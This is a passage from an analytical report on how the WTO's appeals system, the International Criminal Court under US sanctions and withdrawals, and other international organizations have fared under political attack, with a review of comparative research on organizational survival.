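### The interim appeal arrangement

The EU offered Indonesia the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) as an alternative. The MPIA is a substitute arrangement, a parallel agreement that lets a body's supporters keep its function going without the actor blocking it. It rests on Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which lets two governments settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. Members had previously used the article only once, on a factual question in a copyright case.

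In 2020, 16 members agreed to use arbitration under Article 25 for appeals among themselves. Both sides in a dispute agree in advance to abide by the arbitrators' award, so it binds them without a vote of the membership, and the United States cannot block it. The participants choose a standing pool of ten arbitrators, and a random draw decides who hears each case.

The founders included several changes to address the American complaints. They set new time limits, capped the length of submissions and awards, limited what arbitrators may decide, and dropped a provision in an early draft that would have given awards nearly the force of precedent. These changes did not win over the United States, which contested the arrangement's legitimacy from the start, but they let members test some reforms in practice.

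Cambodia joined the WTO arbitration arrangement in September 2026, bringing it to 62 WTO members and 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The 62 include the EU and each of its 27 member states. China, Japan, Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom also take part. The United States, India, Indonesia and South Korea are not among the participants listed in the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), a joint statement by the arrangement's ministers.

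The 60.4% figure overstates how much trade the MPIA protects. It seems to be the participants' combined share of trade, but the MPIA protects a government only when the other party to the dispute has also joined. Much of what China or the EU sells goes to countries that haven't, including the United States, the world's largest economy.

The MPIA has also decided very few cases. Its first award came in 2022 in *Colombia–Frozen Fries*, an EU complaint about Colombian duties on frozen chips. That year the EU and Turkey also resolved an appeal over medicines under Article 25, using a one-off agreement because Turkey was not an MPIA participant. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* examines both cases and warns that there are too few to support firm conclusions. A second MPIA award, on Chinese court orders in patent disputes, followed in July 2025, according to the law firm Aceris Law.

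Pelc argues that a good court's main effect is to deter violations before anyone brings a case, which counting awards misses. He compared how pairs of countries treated each other's trade before and after the MPIA began. Participants imposed fewer harmful measures on one another and introduced more liberalizing ones, and the difference grew over time. This is the best evidence that the MPIA works, but it isn't conclusive, since countries that already meant to trade more freely with each other may have been the most likely to join. He did find, however, that the countries that joined were mainly those with many foreign barriers to challenge, and that having many barriers of their own did not deter them.

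Workarounds like this can easily fail. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the EU built a payment system for trade with Iran that avoided the dollar. Little trade went through it because European banks feared American penalties. The MPIA has done better, probably because it relies only on governments willing to keep a promise to one another, and not on banks.

But it can do nothing about a government that doesn't join. The EU has responded by threatening to retaliate, without the WTO's approval, against countries that appeal rulings to the blocked court. Pelc points out that such retaliation would itself break WTO rules.

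### Reform and money in 2026

In 2022 WTO members set 2024 as the deadline for repairing the dispute system. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), by two long-time observers of the WTO, traces the talks that followed. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, ran informal talks for a year until his government reportedly fired him in February 2024. Usha Dwarka-Canabady took over in May. In December the General Council's chair, Petter Ølberg, reported some progress, but members missed the deadline, and *TIMELINE* reports no known movement since. Positions have moved closer only on helping developing countries use the system.

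WTO ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 and spent a day discussing reform of the whole organization, but reached no meaningful outcome. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said afterwards that the WTO would play a limited role and that the United States would pursue its aims through regional and bilateral deals or alone.

Members held information sessions on dispute reform in the autumn. One option was to make panel reports final. Governments could then no longer block a ruling by appealing to a court that cannot hear the case, but nobody could correct a bad ruling. At the end of October, Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) gave a gloomy account of the wider reform talks. A month later the Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, said that progress across the negotiations was too slow and urged members to aim for results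 at the next ministerial conference, in 2028 (WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026)).

The United States has also grown wary of written accounts of the talks. At a meeting on 27 October, it cautioned the chair against any future report that summarized members' views. The WTO's staff published no news story about that meeting, which has very rarely happened since 2008. Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026) links the omission to growing pressure on the staff. A spokesman said that policy had not changed and that not every meeting needs a story. He may be right, because the WTO published a full account of the November meeting, including the American refusal to appoint judges.

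The WTO has a funding problem similar to the WHO's, but smaller. The United States is responsible for about 11% of the WTO's budget and had not paid its 2024 dues by early 2025, according to AFP's *US ‘in arrears’ at WTO*. By early 2026 it was at least a year behind again. The Express Tribune's *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears*, a Reuters report based on internal documents, describes a plan to cut the year's spending from 204.9 million to 183.4 million Swiss francs, with a hiring freeze and 39 fewer short-term posts. Other governments' late payments also contribute to the problem. In March, 29 members faced penalties for paying late, up from 20 at the end of 2025.

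### What is left of the court

The consensus rule that disabled the Appellate Body also protects its existence and mandate. Members can amend the dispute rules only by consensus, so the United States can keep the court empty but cannot abolish it or narrow its powers unless every other member agrees. The court has no capacity to hear appeals because it has no judges, and the other members cannot supply one, however much money or support they offer.

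The Appellate Body still influences trade rulings, even though the United States has blocked it from hearing appeals. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* reviews the panel rulings since 2019 and finds that panels still follow the Appellate Body's old decisions as precedent. Governments also still bring cases, though fewer than before the block. They started 13 in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

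Whether a ruling is binding now depends on who the parties are. Between two MPIA participants, the loser can appeal and must then accept the result. A country that wins against the United States or India, which are outside the MPIA, may have only a panel's opinion to use in negotiations.

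## The International Criminal Court under sanctions and withdrawals

The United States could leave the WHO and block appointments at the WTO because it belonged to both. It never joined the ICC, so it has used sanctions instead, first on individual officials and since October 2026 on the whole court. African governments had already campaigned against the ICC, accusing it of bias, and several governments had already left while it was investigating their leaders or allies.

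The court sits in The Hague and tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and, under narrower rules, aggression. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, took effect in 2002. The court can prosecute a member state's nationals for acts anywhere, and anyone for acts on a member's territory (van den Berg, 2026, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*). It steps in only when national courts cannot or will not act. It has no police, so it relies on governments to arrest suspects, and its 125 members pay for almost all of its work.

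### The charge of bias against Africa

The complaint that the ICC singles out Africa has some basis. *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* (Duval, 2026) reports that the court has convicted ten people of war crimes or crimes against humanity, all for crimes in Africa. African leaders objected most when the court pursued people in power. In 2009 its judges issued an arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, and Uhuru Kenyatta became president of Kenya in 2013 while facing ICC charges.

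The usual reply is that most of the African countries in the early investigations had asked the court to get involved (Quell, 2026, *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*). This only partly answers the charge. A government that invites the court in usually wants it to prosecute rebels. The court then needs that government's help to gather evidence, which makes it harder to bring cases against the government's own forces.

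Burundi, South Africa and Gambia announced that they would leave the International Criminal Court. In January 2017 the African Union adopted a strategy for collective withdrawal, but the strategy was not binding, and Nigeria and Senegal were among the members that objected. South Africa dropped its plan after one of its courts ruled that the government needed parliament's approval, and Gambia dropped its plan after a new president took office. Of the three, only Burundi left, in October 2017. No other African country announced an exit until 2025.

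The court has since investigated crimes in Georgia, Myanmar, Afghanistan, the Palestinian territories, the Philippines, Venezuela and Ukraine. It issued warrants for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in 2023 and for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in 2024. These cases weakened the charge that the court pursues only Africans, but also brought it into conflict with governments far more able to hurt it.

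### Leaving under investigation

A withdrawal takes effect one year after a government gives notice. The court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member, at least where the court was already looking into them.

The Philippines tested this rule. In February 2018 the ICC's prosecutor began a preliminary examination of killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. The next month Duterte announced that the country would leave the court, and it left in March 2019. The court continued with the case. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested Duterte, by then out of office, at Manila's airport on an ICC warrant, and the government flew him to The Hague the same day. His lawyers argued that the court had lost jurisdiction when the country left, but pre-trial judges rejected this argument in October 2025. His trial for crimes against humanity opened on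 30 November 2026, according to Naharnet's *Under sanctions from Washington, International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026), an Associated Press report. His lawyers reject the charges.

Duterte's case is good evidence that leaving the ICC does not protect a country's leaders from prosecution for earlier acts. It is weaker evidence that the court can get them into custody, because his arrest depended on Philippine politics. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had refused to cooperate with the court and began to do so only after falling out with the Duterte family. In Burundi, where no such split occurred, the judges authorized a full investigation two days before the country's exit took effect, and no trial has followed.

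Other governments have left, or tried to, for the sake of an ally. Hungary announced its exit in April 2025 while hosting Netanyahu, whom it had a duty to arrest. The military rulers of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced theirs later that year, accusing the court of "neocolonial repression". They have moved closer to Russia, whose president faces an arrest warrant from the court, but they may also have wanted to protect themselves. Mel O'Brien, a specialist in international law, told Quell that they wanted to avoid accountability for harming their own people.

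| Country | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Burundi | before the 2017 exit | Out since October 2017; no trial |
| Philippines | 2018 | Out since March 2019; former president on trial |
| Hungary | 2025 | Staying, after a new government took office and parliament voted |
| Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger | 2025 | Exit announced |
| Venezuela | 2026 | Exit announced; investigation continues |
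| Chad | July 2026 | Exit announced |
| Nauru | 2026 | Exit announced |
| Tajikistan | November 2026 | Exit announced |

Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) reported that Venezuela, Chad, Nauru and Tajikistan announced their exits after American pressure. Chad's foreign minister said that an American official had asked the country on 23 July to reconsider its membership. Four days later Chad said it would leave, complaining that the court focused on Africa and that its effectiveness was "limited and uneven" (The Straits Times, *Chad joins growing list of countries to withdraw from ICC*, 2026). Chad thus used an old African grievance to help justify a decision that Washington had asked for.

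These announcements don't yet amount to a mass departure. When Trump urged members to leave in September, only Nauru, a Pacific island state, complied, according to Reuters' *Only Naoero heeds Trump’s call to abandon ICC* (2026). News reports in December still put the court's membership at 125, the same as when Ukraine joined in 2025, so none of the seven pending exits seems to have taken effect.

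Chad's complaint about results is fair. Ten convictions since 2002 is a poor return for a court that now costs nearly €200 million a year. The court cannot try people whom governments refuse to arrest, such as Putin and Netanyahu, but some cases failed for other reasons. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Kenyatta in 2014 because they lacked evidence, though they blamed the Kenyan government for obstructing them. A court may also deter crimes without trying anyone, but nobody has a reliable way to measure that.

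### The American objection

American suspicion of the ICC predates Trump. President Clinton signed the Rome Statute in December 2000, and George W. Bush renounced the signature, citing fears of political prosecutions of Americans. In September 2020 the first Trump administration sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and a senior colleague over an investigation of American personnel and others in the Afghanistan war. Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021.

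The current dispute began with the warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Israel is not a member of the court, but the State of Palestine and Afghanistan are. Massoud (2026), in *US sanctions imposed on ICC president and senior lawyer*, quotes Rubio as saying that the court has pursued officials "whose government has not consented to ICC jurisdiction". The US government wants the court to try only nationals of its member states.

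The main reply is that such consent is not normally necessary. A country can try a foreigner for a murder on its soil without asking the foreigner's government, and ICC members have given the court the same power. This argument is persuasive for ordinary soldiers and officials, but less so for a serving president or prime minister, whom another country's courts usually cannot try. American governments have also been inconsistent. Biden called the warrant for Putin justified, although Russia isn't a member either. The rule Washington now proposes would remove the legal basis for both that warrant and Netanyahu's.

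### What the sanctions do

Trump's executive order of February 2025 targeted anyone who helps the ICC investigate the United States or its allies, according to *Defending Justice* (2025), a legal brief from the Palestinian rights group Al-Haq. The first person sanctioned was Karim Khan, the court's prosecutor since 2021. Four judges followed in June 2025, two over the Netanyahu warrant and two over the Afghanistan investigation (Gulf Today, *EU urged to activate laws to block US sanctions against ICC judges*, 2025). In August 2026 the administration added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye (EEAS, *International Criminal Court*, 2026). Thirteen people are now under sanctions, including nine of the court's 18 judges.

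A listing freezes whatever the person owns in the United States and bars them from entering the country. It also forbids American people and companies to do business with them, which causes most of the harm. A judge may have no American property, but her bank needs dollars and her email may run on American software. Foreign firms that deal with a listed person risk "secondary" sanctions of their own, so a European bank may decide to drop the customer. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge listed in August 2025, has said that he lost his Amazon and PayPal accounts and that Expedia cancelled his booking for a hotel in France. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court.

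On 9 October 2026 the United States added the court itself to its sanctions list. DAWN (2026), an advocacy group suing the administration, said that Americans who make any transaction with the ICC without a licence now face up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury issued four general licences the same day. Their titles, reproduced in the sanctions blog post Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), show that one covers "certain transactions" with the court and the others cover telecommunications and enterprise software, pensions, and some detainees. American companies have until 7 April 2027 to end their dealings with the court.

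The order also affects people outside the court. The ICC depends on outside lawyers, researchers and charities to represent victims and supply evidence. Some already hesitate to do this for fear of retaliation, according to the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026). The Coalition supports the ICC and was lobbying for help, but the court's Trust Fund for Victims described a concrete case to the Associated Press, in which a partner pulled out of a medical project over the sanctions and delayed it by more than a year.

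### How the court adapted

The ICC began to prepare well before the United States put it on its sanctions list. In September 2025 it paid its staff for the rest of the year in advance, in case banks cut it off. It looked for new banking and software suppliers, and decided to replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a German open-source package. That should make it harder for an American company to lock staff out of their documents and data. In November 2026 the members held their annual meeting in The Hague instead of New York, because the sanctions would have made it difficult to meet there.

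Three of the listed judges are also suing the US government to overturn the sanctions and the order behind them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. A win would help the court more than any change of supplier.

Access to banking is the court's hardest problem. Replacing a word processor is easier than paying several hundred employees and a network of field offices without a bank. Pieter Omtzigt, a former Dutch legislator, has suggested that central banks open accounts for the court. Central banks have less to fear from American penalties than commercial banks do, though they would still need governments willing to back them.

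### What the member states did

ICC members have issued many statements about the sanctions. *‘Piece by piece’* (Quell, 2026) reports that Canada, Denmark, Germany, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom jointly expressed strong disagreement with the October sanctions. The EU said that it "deeply regrets" them, according to *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system* (The Brussels Times, 2026), and had used the same words about the August listings.

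The EU has a stronger tool, a 1996 law called the blocking statute. It forbids European people and companies from complying with any foreign sanctions the EU adds to a list, and lets them claim damages for losses those sanctions cause. Duval points out that the European Commission could add the sanctions on the ICC to the list without waiting for governments or the European Parliament to vote in favor.

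Supporters have been asking the Commission to act for two years:

- Human Rights Watch (2024) urged it to prepare the statute in November 2024, before Trump returned to office.
- Belgium and Slovenia asked in June 2025.
- Spain and Slovenia asked in May 2026, and Eunews (2026) found no sign of whether the Commission agreed.
- Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, called for prompt activation in November 2026, before the American licence runs out.

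The Commission still hadn't acted by 4 December. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice, said it was ready to take any measure needed to protect the court's work, but there was still room for diplomacy (Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*). The Commission had recently published a notice about European companies continuing to serve the court.

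There are reasons for caution about the statute, which the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, has called the "nuclear option". The EU used it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, but like the EU's payment system it did little good, because companies had too much to lose in America. Duval argues that the ICC is an easier case, since a firm that supplies the court with catering or electricity has little to lose in the United States. That is probably true of caterers, but the court most needs banks and technology companies, which have as much to lose as they did over Iran. The statute would give a willing bank legal cover and some reason to keep serving the court, but it would not protect the bank from American penalties.

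On 7 December the members unanimously agreed to set up a contact group of up to 11 states to seek relief from the sanctions (van den Berg, 2026, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*). They did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate political and military leaders. Some members would go further. At an earlier meeting, diplomats circulated talking points that included narrowing the court's jurisdiction and ending prosecutions of sitting heads of state. Several diplomats told van den Berg privately that the position of leaders from non-member states could be "clarified".

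A concession might not end the campaign. The United States has at least named a change it wants, which it never did at the WTO, and the EU welcomed its readiness to talk. But Rubio has promised to dismantle the ICC "brick by brick, if necessary." If members offer him a narrower court, he may accept it and still keep the sanctions.

### The prosecutor's removal

While under attack from outside, the court also had to deal with a female aide's accusation of sexual misconduct against its prosecutor, Khan. The allegations, which he denies, became public in October 2024, a month before the judges issued the Netanyahu warrant. Khan went on leave in May 2025 during a United Nations investigation, and his two deputies took over. The United States then sanctioned both deputies, so within three months the office had lost much of its leadership to two unrelated causes.

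In March 2026 a panel of three judges advised, in a non-binding opinion, that the evidence did not sufficiently support the allegations against chief prosecutor Karim Khan. On 24 July, 82 of the 125 members voted to remove him for "serious misconduct" and a "serious breach of duty", as Xinhua's *ICC Prosecutor Karim Khan removed from office over alleged sexual misconduct* (2026) reported. No chief prosecutor had been removed this way before, according to NPR's *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026).

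Duval describes the allegations as part of a "fierce campaign" against Khan after the warrants. The timing makes that suspicion understandable, but the complaint may still be true, and an institution that treats every accusation as sabotage makes it easier for its officials to misbehave. The members were right to handle the matter as what they called "an internal workplace complaint", separate from the dispute over Israel. The warrants don't depend on Khan's conduct, because judges reviewed the evidence and issued them.

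The procedure served the court less well. It took 21 months, which gave critics an unresolved scandal to point to and let Khan's defenders suspect a plot. Members then departed from the judges' advice in a closed-door vote (Global Issues, *International Criminal Court Prosecutor Karim Khan dismissed*, 2026), so outsiders cannot easily judge whether they had good reason. The removal also came in the month Rubio launched his campaign to dismantle the court.

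### Where the court stands in late 2026

The ICC's existence is fairly secure on paper. The United States has no vote in it, and 118 members will remain if all seven pending withdrawals go through. None of the seven pays a large share of the budget.

The court's mandate has not changed and would be hard to change, because an amendment to the rules on jurisdiction would need ratification by seven-eighths of the members, or 110 of the current 125. The more likely danger is that prosecutors will avoid cases that would anger Washington, which would happen without a vote.

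The court's capacity has suffered most and could decline much further. The court still functions. Its members met to approve a budget and elect judges, and it opened the Duterte trial, its biggest so far. But it has lost its elected prosecutor, half its judges are under sanctions, and it must find ways to operate without American suppliers. If no bank will handle its money after April, it could stop working even though no member voted to close it.

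The court's influence depends heavily on who the suspect is. A former president is on trial in The Hague because his country's government chose to send him, while Putin and Netanyahu remain in office and travel to countries that won't arrest them. Iva Vukušić, a researcher at Utrecht University, asked of the court's member states, "Are they willing to defend it if it costs them something real?" European governments have until the American deadline of 7 April 2027 to decide whether to use the blocking statute.

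## What comparative research says about which organizations last

The WHO, the WTO and the ICC are all large, famous and still in existence. Lessons drawn only from them could easily be wrong, because smaller bodies with the same defences may have disappeared unnoticed. Political scientists have addressed this problem by counting defunct organizations as well as surviving ones, and by comparing how dozens of organizations fared after similar attacks.

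### How often organizations die

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 international organizations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Their average age at death was 23, and more than a fifth died within ten years of their founding. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni was testing the assumption, once common among scholars, that international organizations almost never die.

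She counted an organization as dead if its members dissolved it, replaced it with something substantially different, merged it into another body or let its treaty expire. She also counted it as dead after ten years without a meeting or any other sign of activity.

Other organizations often succeed or absorb those that die in this sense. Of the 218, 61 had a successor, and 40 merged with or joined another organization. Members dissolved another 58 outright, and 48 faded away. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, studied 26 major organizations that governments had terminated and found that legal arrangements and assets carried over to other bodies in 21 cases. When the International Refugee Organization closed in 1952, for example, much of its work passed to the UN High Commissioner for Refugees.

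Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also studied which kinds of organization last, using survival analysis. This method estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an organization's risk of dying in a given year, if it has survived until then. Organizations with worldwide membership outlived regional ones, and those with several broad functions outlived those with a single narrow one. She attributes this to a broad organization's ability to shift its work elsewhere when one region or issue goes badly.

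Technical and scientific bodies were less likely to die than other types. Those that did die often did so in peacetime, and governments frequently set up a new body to do a similar job. Security organizations died more often, usually during geopolitical upheaval, and governments tended not to replace them. War was dangerous for organizations generally. Eight died between 1910 and 1919, 19% of those then in existence, compared with one in the decade before. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, also finds that outside shocks are a leading cause of death.

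A count of deaths misses organizations that exist in name but do very little, which the political scientist Julia Gray calls "zombies". She studied international economic organizations and found that only about half were functioning. The rest were zombies or dead. Some zombies revive. For example, the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African organization, stopped holding meetings in 1994 and started again in 2012.

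Eilstrup-Sangiovanni knew of this problem but classified organizations only as living or dead, because nobody could measure the vitality of every organization over two centuries. Her choice is reasonable, but it makes her figures a poor guide to hollowing out. They count the WTO as alive, for example, and don't reflect the loss of its appeals court.

### Size of the staff

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested whether an organization's design affects its survival. They drew a sample of 150 organizations from a list of 534, balanced by region and policy field, and added prominent ones the draw had missed, such as the UN and the ICC. By 2014, 89 still existed and 36 had died. Members had replaced another 16 with new organizations and merged nine into existing ones.

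Only the size of an organization's secretariat, its permanent staff, significantly predicted death. Debre and Dijkstra split organizations at 50 staff, roughly the median, and found that the larger ones were less likely to die. Staff numbers don't simply reflect the number of members. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons, had 42 member states and 13 staff, while a Latin American body for plant and animal health had eight founding members and 300 staff.

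A larger staff could plausibly help an organization survive. A secretariat of ten can organize meetings and translate documents, while a larger one has experts whom members rely on and people with the time to broker compromises or find new supporters. Its employees also have jobs and pensions to protect.

But the result has two weaknesses. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that powerful governments may give large staffs to the organizations they already want to keep, in which case staff size would reflect support rather than cause survival. Also, exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. If historical sources gave no sign of a sizable bureaucracy, Debre and Dijkstra recorded the organization as small. A failed organization that left few records was therefore more likely to count as small, which could by itself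 produce part of the link between staff size and survival.

A check of old yearbooks, meant to show whether dying organizations had merely shrunk before the end, found that very few had moved from one size group to the other. Even so, a threshold of 50 can't explain much about the WHO, the WTO and the ICC, which are all well above it and have had very different troubles.

Debre and Dijkstra found that flexible rules made no measurable difference to an organization's survival. They had expected organizations to last longer if their treaties allowed amendments, withdrawals, loosely defined tasks or majority voting, since negotiators often include such provisions to help an organization cope with shocks. But the sample included only 36 deaths, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

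The two studies disagree about membership, so the same caution applies here. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that a large and varied membership helped organizations survive. Debre and Dijkstra found that membership size had no significant effect on whether organizations died, and that organizations whose members disagreed more were more likely to be replaced. A varied membership may protect an organization against a shock in one region while making it harder to run.

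The largest international organizations rarely die. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, found 21 cases since 1815, a much lower rate than among minor ones. In some cases members decided that replacing the organization was worthwhile, and in others the organization could not defend itself. A large organization under attack today is probably more likely to lose money, staff or powers than to be dissolved.

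### Whether lost legitimacy does the damage

*Global Legitimacy Crises* (Sommerer, Agné and colleagues, 2022) tests whether attacks on an institution's legitimacy harm it, using 32 organizations between 1985 and 2020. It uses media reports to identify public challenges by governments and others, such as protesters, and looks for periods when the challenges amounted to a crisis, which some of the organizations never had.

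Sommerer and colleagues then examined what happened to three kinds of capacity: material resources such as budget and staff, formal powers and policy scope, and the ability to make decisions. More often than not, an organization became stronger after a crisis. They argue that a crisis draws attention to an organization most people had ignored, and that some of those who start paying attention want to fix or defend it. The WHO's members did something similar when they raised their own dues.

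Whether the effects were mainly good or bad depended on who made the challenge and on features of the organization. The book closely follows the WTO and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty underlying the Paris Agreement. Good and bad effects were intertwined in both, and sometimes reached beyond the organization.

This is evidence that criticism isn't always fatal, but it doesn't show that criticism is good for an organization. Important and growing organizations attract more public attacks than obscure ones, so some that grew stronger after a crisis might have done so anyway. News reports also record what people say in public, which is only indirect evidence of whether anyone's belief in the organization changed.

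Dellmuth and Tallberg published an experiment in 2021 with almost 10,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They showed people criticism or praise of an international organization, varied who the message came from, and then asked about confidence in the organization. Criticism had more effect than praise. Messages from national governments and civil society groups had more effect than messages from the organizations themselves. Whether a message concerned procedures or performance mattered little.

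An organization is therefore poorly placed to answer its critics, because praise persuades people less than criticism does and the organization itself is the least persuasive source. This may help explain why the WHO's careful rebuttal of the American charges achieved so little. A friendly government or a respected charity would probably be a better advocate. But the experiment measured opinion soon after people read a message, and opinion can return to where it was. A government also doesn't need to persuade the public before it blocks appointments or withholds money.

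### After the United States leaves

Losing a powerful member affects an organization more directly than criticism does. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild 2021), a conference paper, collects 115 cases between 1945 and 2020 in which the United States abandoned an international organization or agreement. The cases include formal exits, complete funding cuts, and agreements that the United States signed but never ratified.

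He compared up to ten years before each withdrawal with up to ten years after it. An institution counted as resilient only if participation held steady, the remaining members kept their commitments, and regular meetings continued. If any of the three declined, he counted the institution as decaying. By this fairly strict standard 75 of the 115, or 65%, were resilient. Organizations did better than agreements, at 80% against 55%. (His figures for the two groups add up to 76 resilient cases, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the pattern.)

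He then estimated how four features changed the probability of resilience, holding other characteristics constant:

| Feature | Change in the probability of resilience |
|---|---|
| One-unit increase in an index of institutional strength | +38 percentage points |
| The United States still matters to the institution's work, or undermines it from outside | −29 points |
| The institution deals with human rights | +28 points |
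| Each additional powerful member state | +2.5 points |

The index of institutional strength combines precise and binding rules, an independent secretariat, and powers to monitor members, settle disputes and enforce rules. The effect of powerful members adds up to about 62 points between an institution with none and one with the most, though it looks small. Heinkelmann-Wild used human rights as a stand-in for legitimacy, on the theory that governments find it embarrassing to abandon an institution whose values they publicly endorse. This rough measure doesn't capture the reputation of any particular institution.

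The finding about American relevance needs similar care. No dataset records whether an institution can do its job without the United States, so Heinkelmann-Wild judged each case from newspapers, think tank reports and academic work. Someone who knows that an institution declined may be quicker to conclude that it needed the United States. He also counted how many powerful states belonged to each institution, which is easier to measure than whether any of them took the lead.

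The second American withdrawal from the WHO tests his results, because it came after he wrote. He had used the WHO as an example of resilience after the first attempt. It has a large staff and many powerful members, so under his model it would presumably be likely to survive. But other members have not filled the gap in its budget, and Argentina has tried to leave too. By his rules the WHO would now probably count as decaying, even though it is in no danger of closing. A large staff and powerful members evidently don't guarantee that the remaining members will replace lost funding.

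*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an early version of von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), examined withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and found that one member's departure could have no effect on an organization's lifespan, but several departures raised the risk of its death. The exit of a region's dominant power sometimes led the remaining members to reform the organization, and countries that had left sometimes came back. The string of ICC exits announced under American pressure is therefore more worrying than the small budget contributions of the countries involved would suggest.

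### What an organization's officials can do

Large samples provide little detail about what officials did when an attack came. In *Donald Trump and the survival strategies of international organisations*, Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues (2022) compared NATO, the UNFCCC and the WTO, all of which Trump attacked in his first term. They conducted 67 interviews with secretariat staff, government officials and experts. They asked whether each organization had strong leaders, a clear chain of command, useful formal powers and external allies.

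NATO had all four. Trump mainly complained that European allies spent too little on defence and that the alliance was too hostile to Russia. NATO's Secretary-General, Jens Stoltenberg, embraced the first complaint. He thanked Trump for his leadership and went on Fox News to credit him with an extra $100 billion in allied spending. At the 2018 summit he turned a session on Ukraine and Georgia into an emergency discussion of who was paying what.

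NATO officials quietly resisted Trump on Russia. They and American diplomats persuaded the allies to agree on the 2018 summit declaration before Trump arrived, so that he could not derail it. Stoltenberg said little about Russia when he stood next to Trump, and kept in touch with sympathetic people in the Pentagon and Congress. By the end of his term, Trump was praising the alliance.

The UNFCCC's officials were in a weaker position. Their executive secretary could not get a meeting with the US Secretary of State in 2017. But since the United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate agreement, in 2001, the staff had built up contacts with cities, companies and campaign groups. When Trump announced that the country would leave the Paris Agreement, about 1,200 governors, mayors, business leaders and university heads pledged to keep to its goals. An American coalition also offered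 to pay part of the missing US contribution. No wave of exits followed, and Biden rejoined on his first day in office.

WTO officials mounted no real defence of the Appellate Body, for several reasons:

- The Director-General, Roberto Azevêdo, took a neutral position and avoided the subject in public. He stayed on the sidelines in 2018 when the Trump administration wanted the head of the Appellate Body's secretariat fired.
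- That secretariat was separate from the WTO's main staff, which protected the judges' independence but left nobody in a position to organize a joint response.
- WTO staff can assist negotiations but have little formal power over anything else.
- The organization had few friends in Washington, where both parties were unhappy with it.

The previous Director-General, Pascal Lamy, had at least tried to respond to American concerns by moving staff and limiting the number of judges' assistants. So Azevêdo could have done more in the job, although a bolder leader probably could not have saved the court. NATO's officials had a large advantage because much of the American government wanted them to succeed. That outside support may explain both their good strategy and the good result. Dijkstra and colleagues do not claim that the officials' actions caused the outcomes.

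### The UN Population Fund

NATO could win Trump over, but some organizations face an opponent who objects to their basic purpose. The UN Population Fund promotes sexual and reproductive health, and three Republican presidents have cut its US funding. Political scientist Gisela Hirschmann studied how it coped with the cuts, and Duck of Minerva's *How international organizations can resist political shocks* (2022) summarizes her research.

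The first cut, under Reagan, took the fund by surprise. The fund was about 15 years old, small and without much independence, and the United States supplied a quarter of its core budget. In the large studies, young organizations and those with small staffs are less likely to survive. The fund looked for other donors and set up a fundraising office in 1987, and contributions from donors other than the United States doubled within ten years.

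The fund was in a stronger position when George W. Bush cut its funding again. Other donor governments supported it and criticized the United States on the fund's executive board, and even Afghanistan gave a symbolic $100. The fund opened an office in Brussels to seek European money and approached private foundations. Two American women started a campaign that asked 34 million of their fellow citizens to help make up the loss.

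By the time Trump took office, the fund had learned to prepare. It secured promises from other major donors before he announced any cut, and later hired fundraisers and communications staff from the private sector. Hirschmann concludes that the fund grew despite the attacks and that its staff's work was crucial.

This example is encouraging, but it is a single case and a known success. Nobody has compared it with similar funds that tried the same approach and failed. It also depended on being free to accept voluntary donations, which are less useful when donors earmark them, as the WHO found.

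### Attacks on practices and attacks on principles

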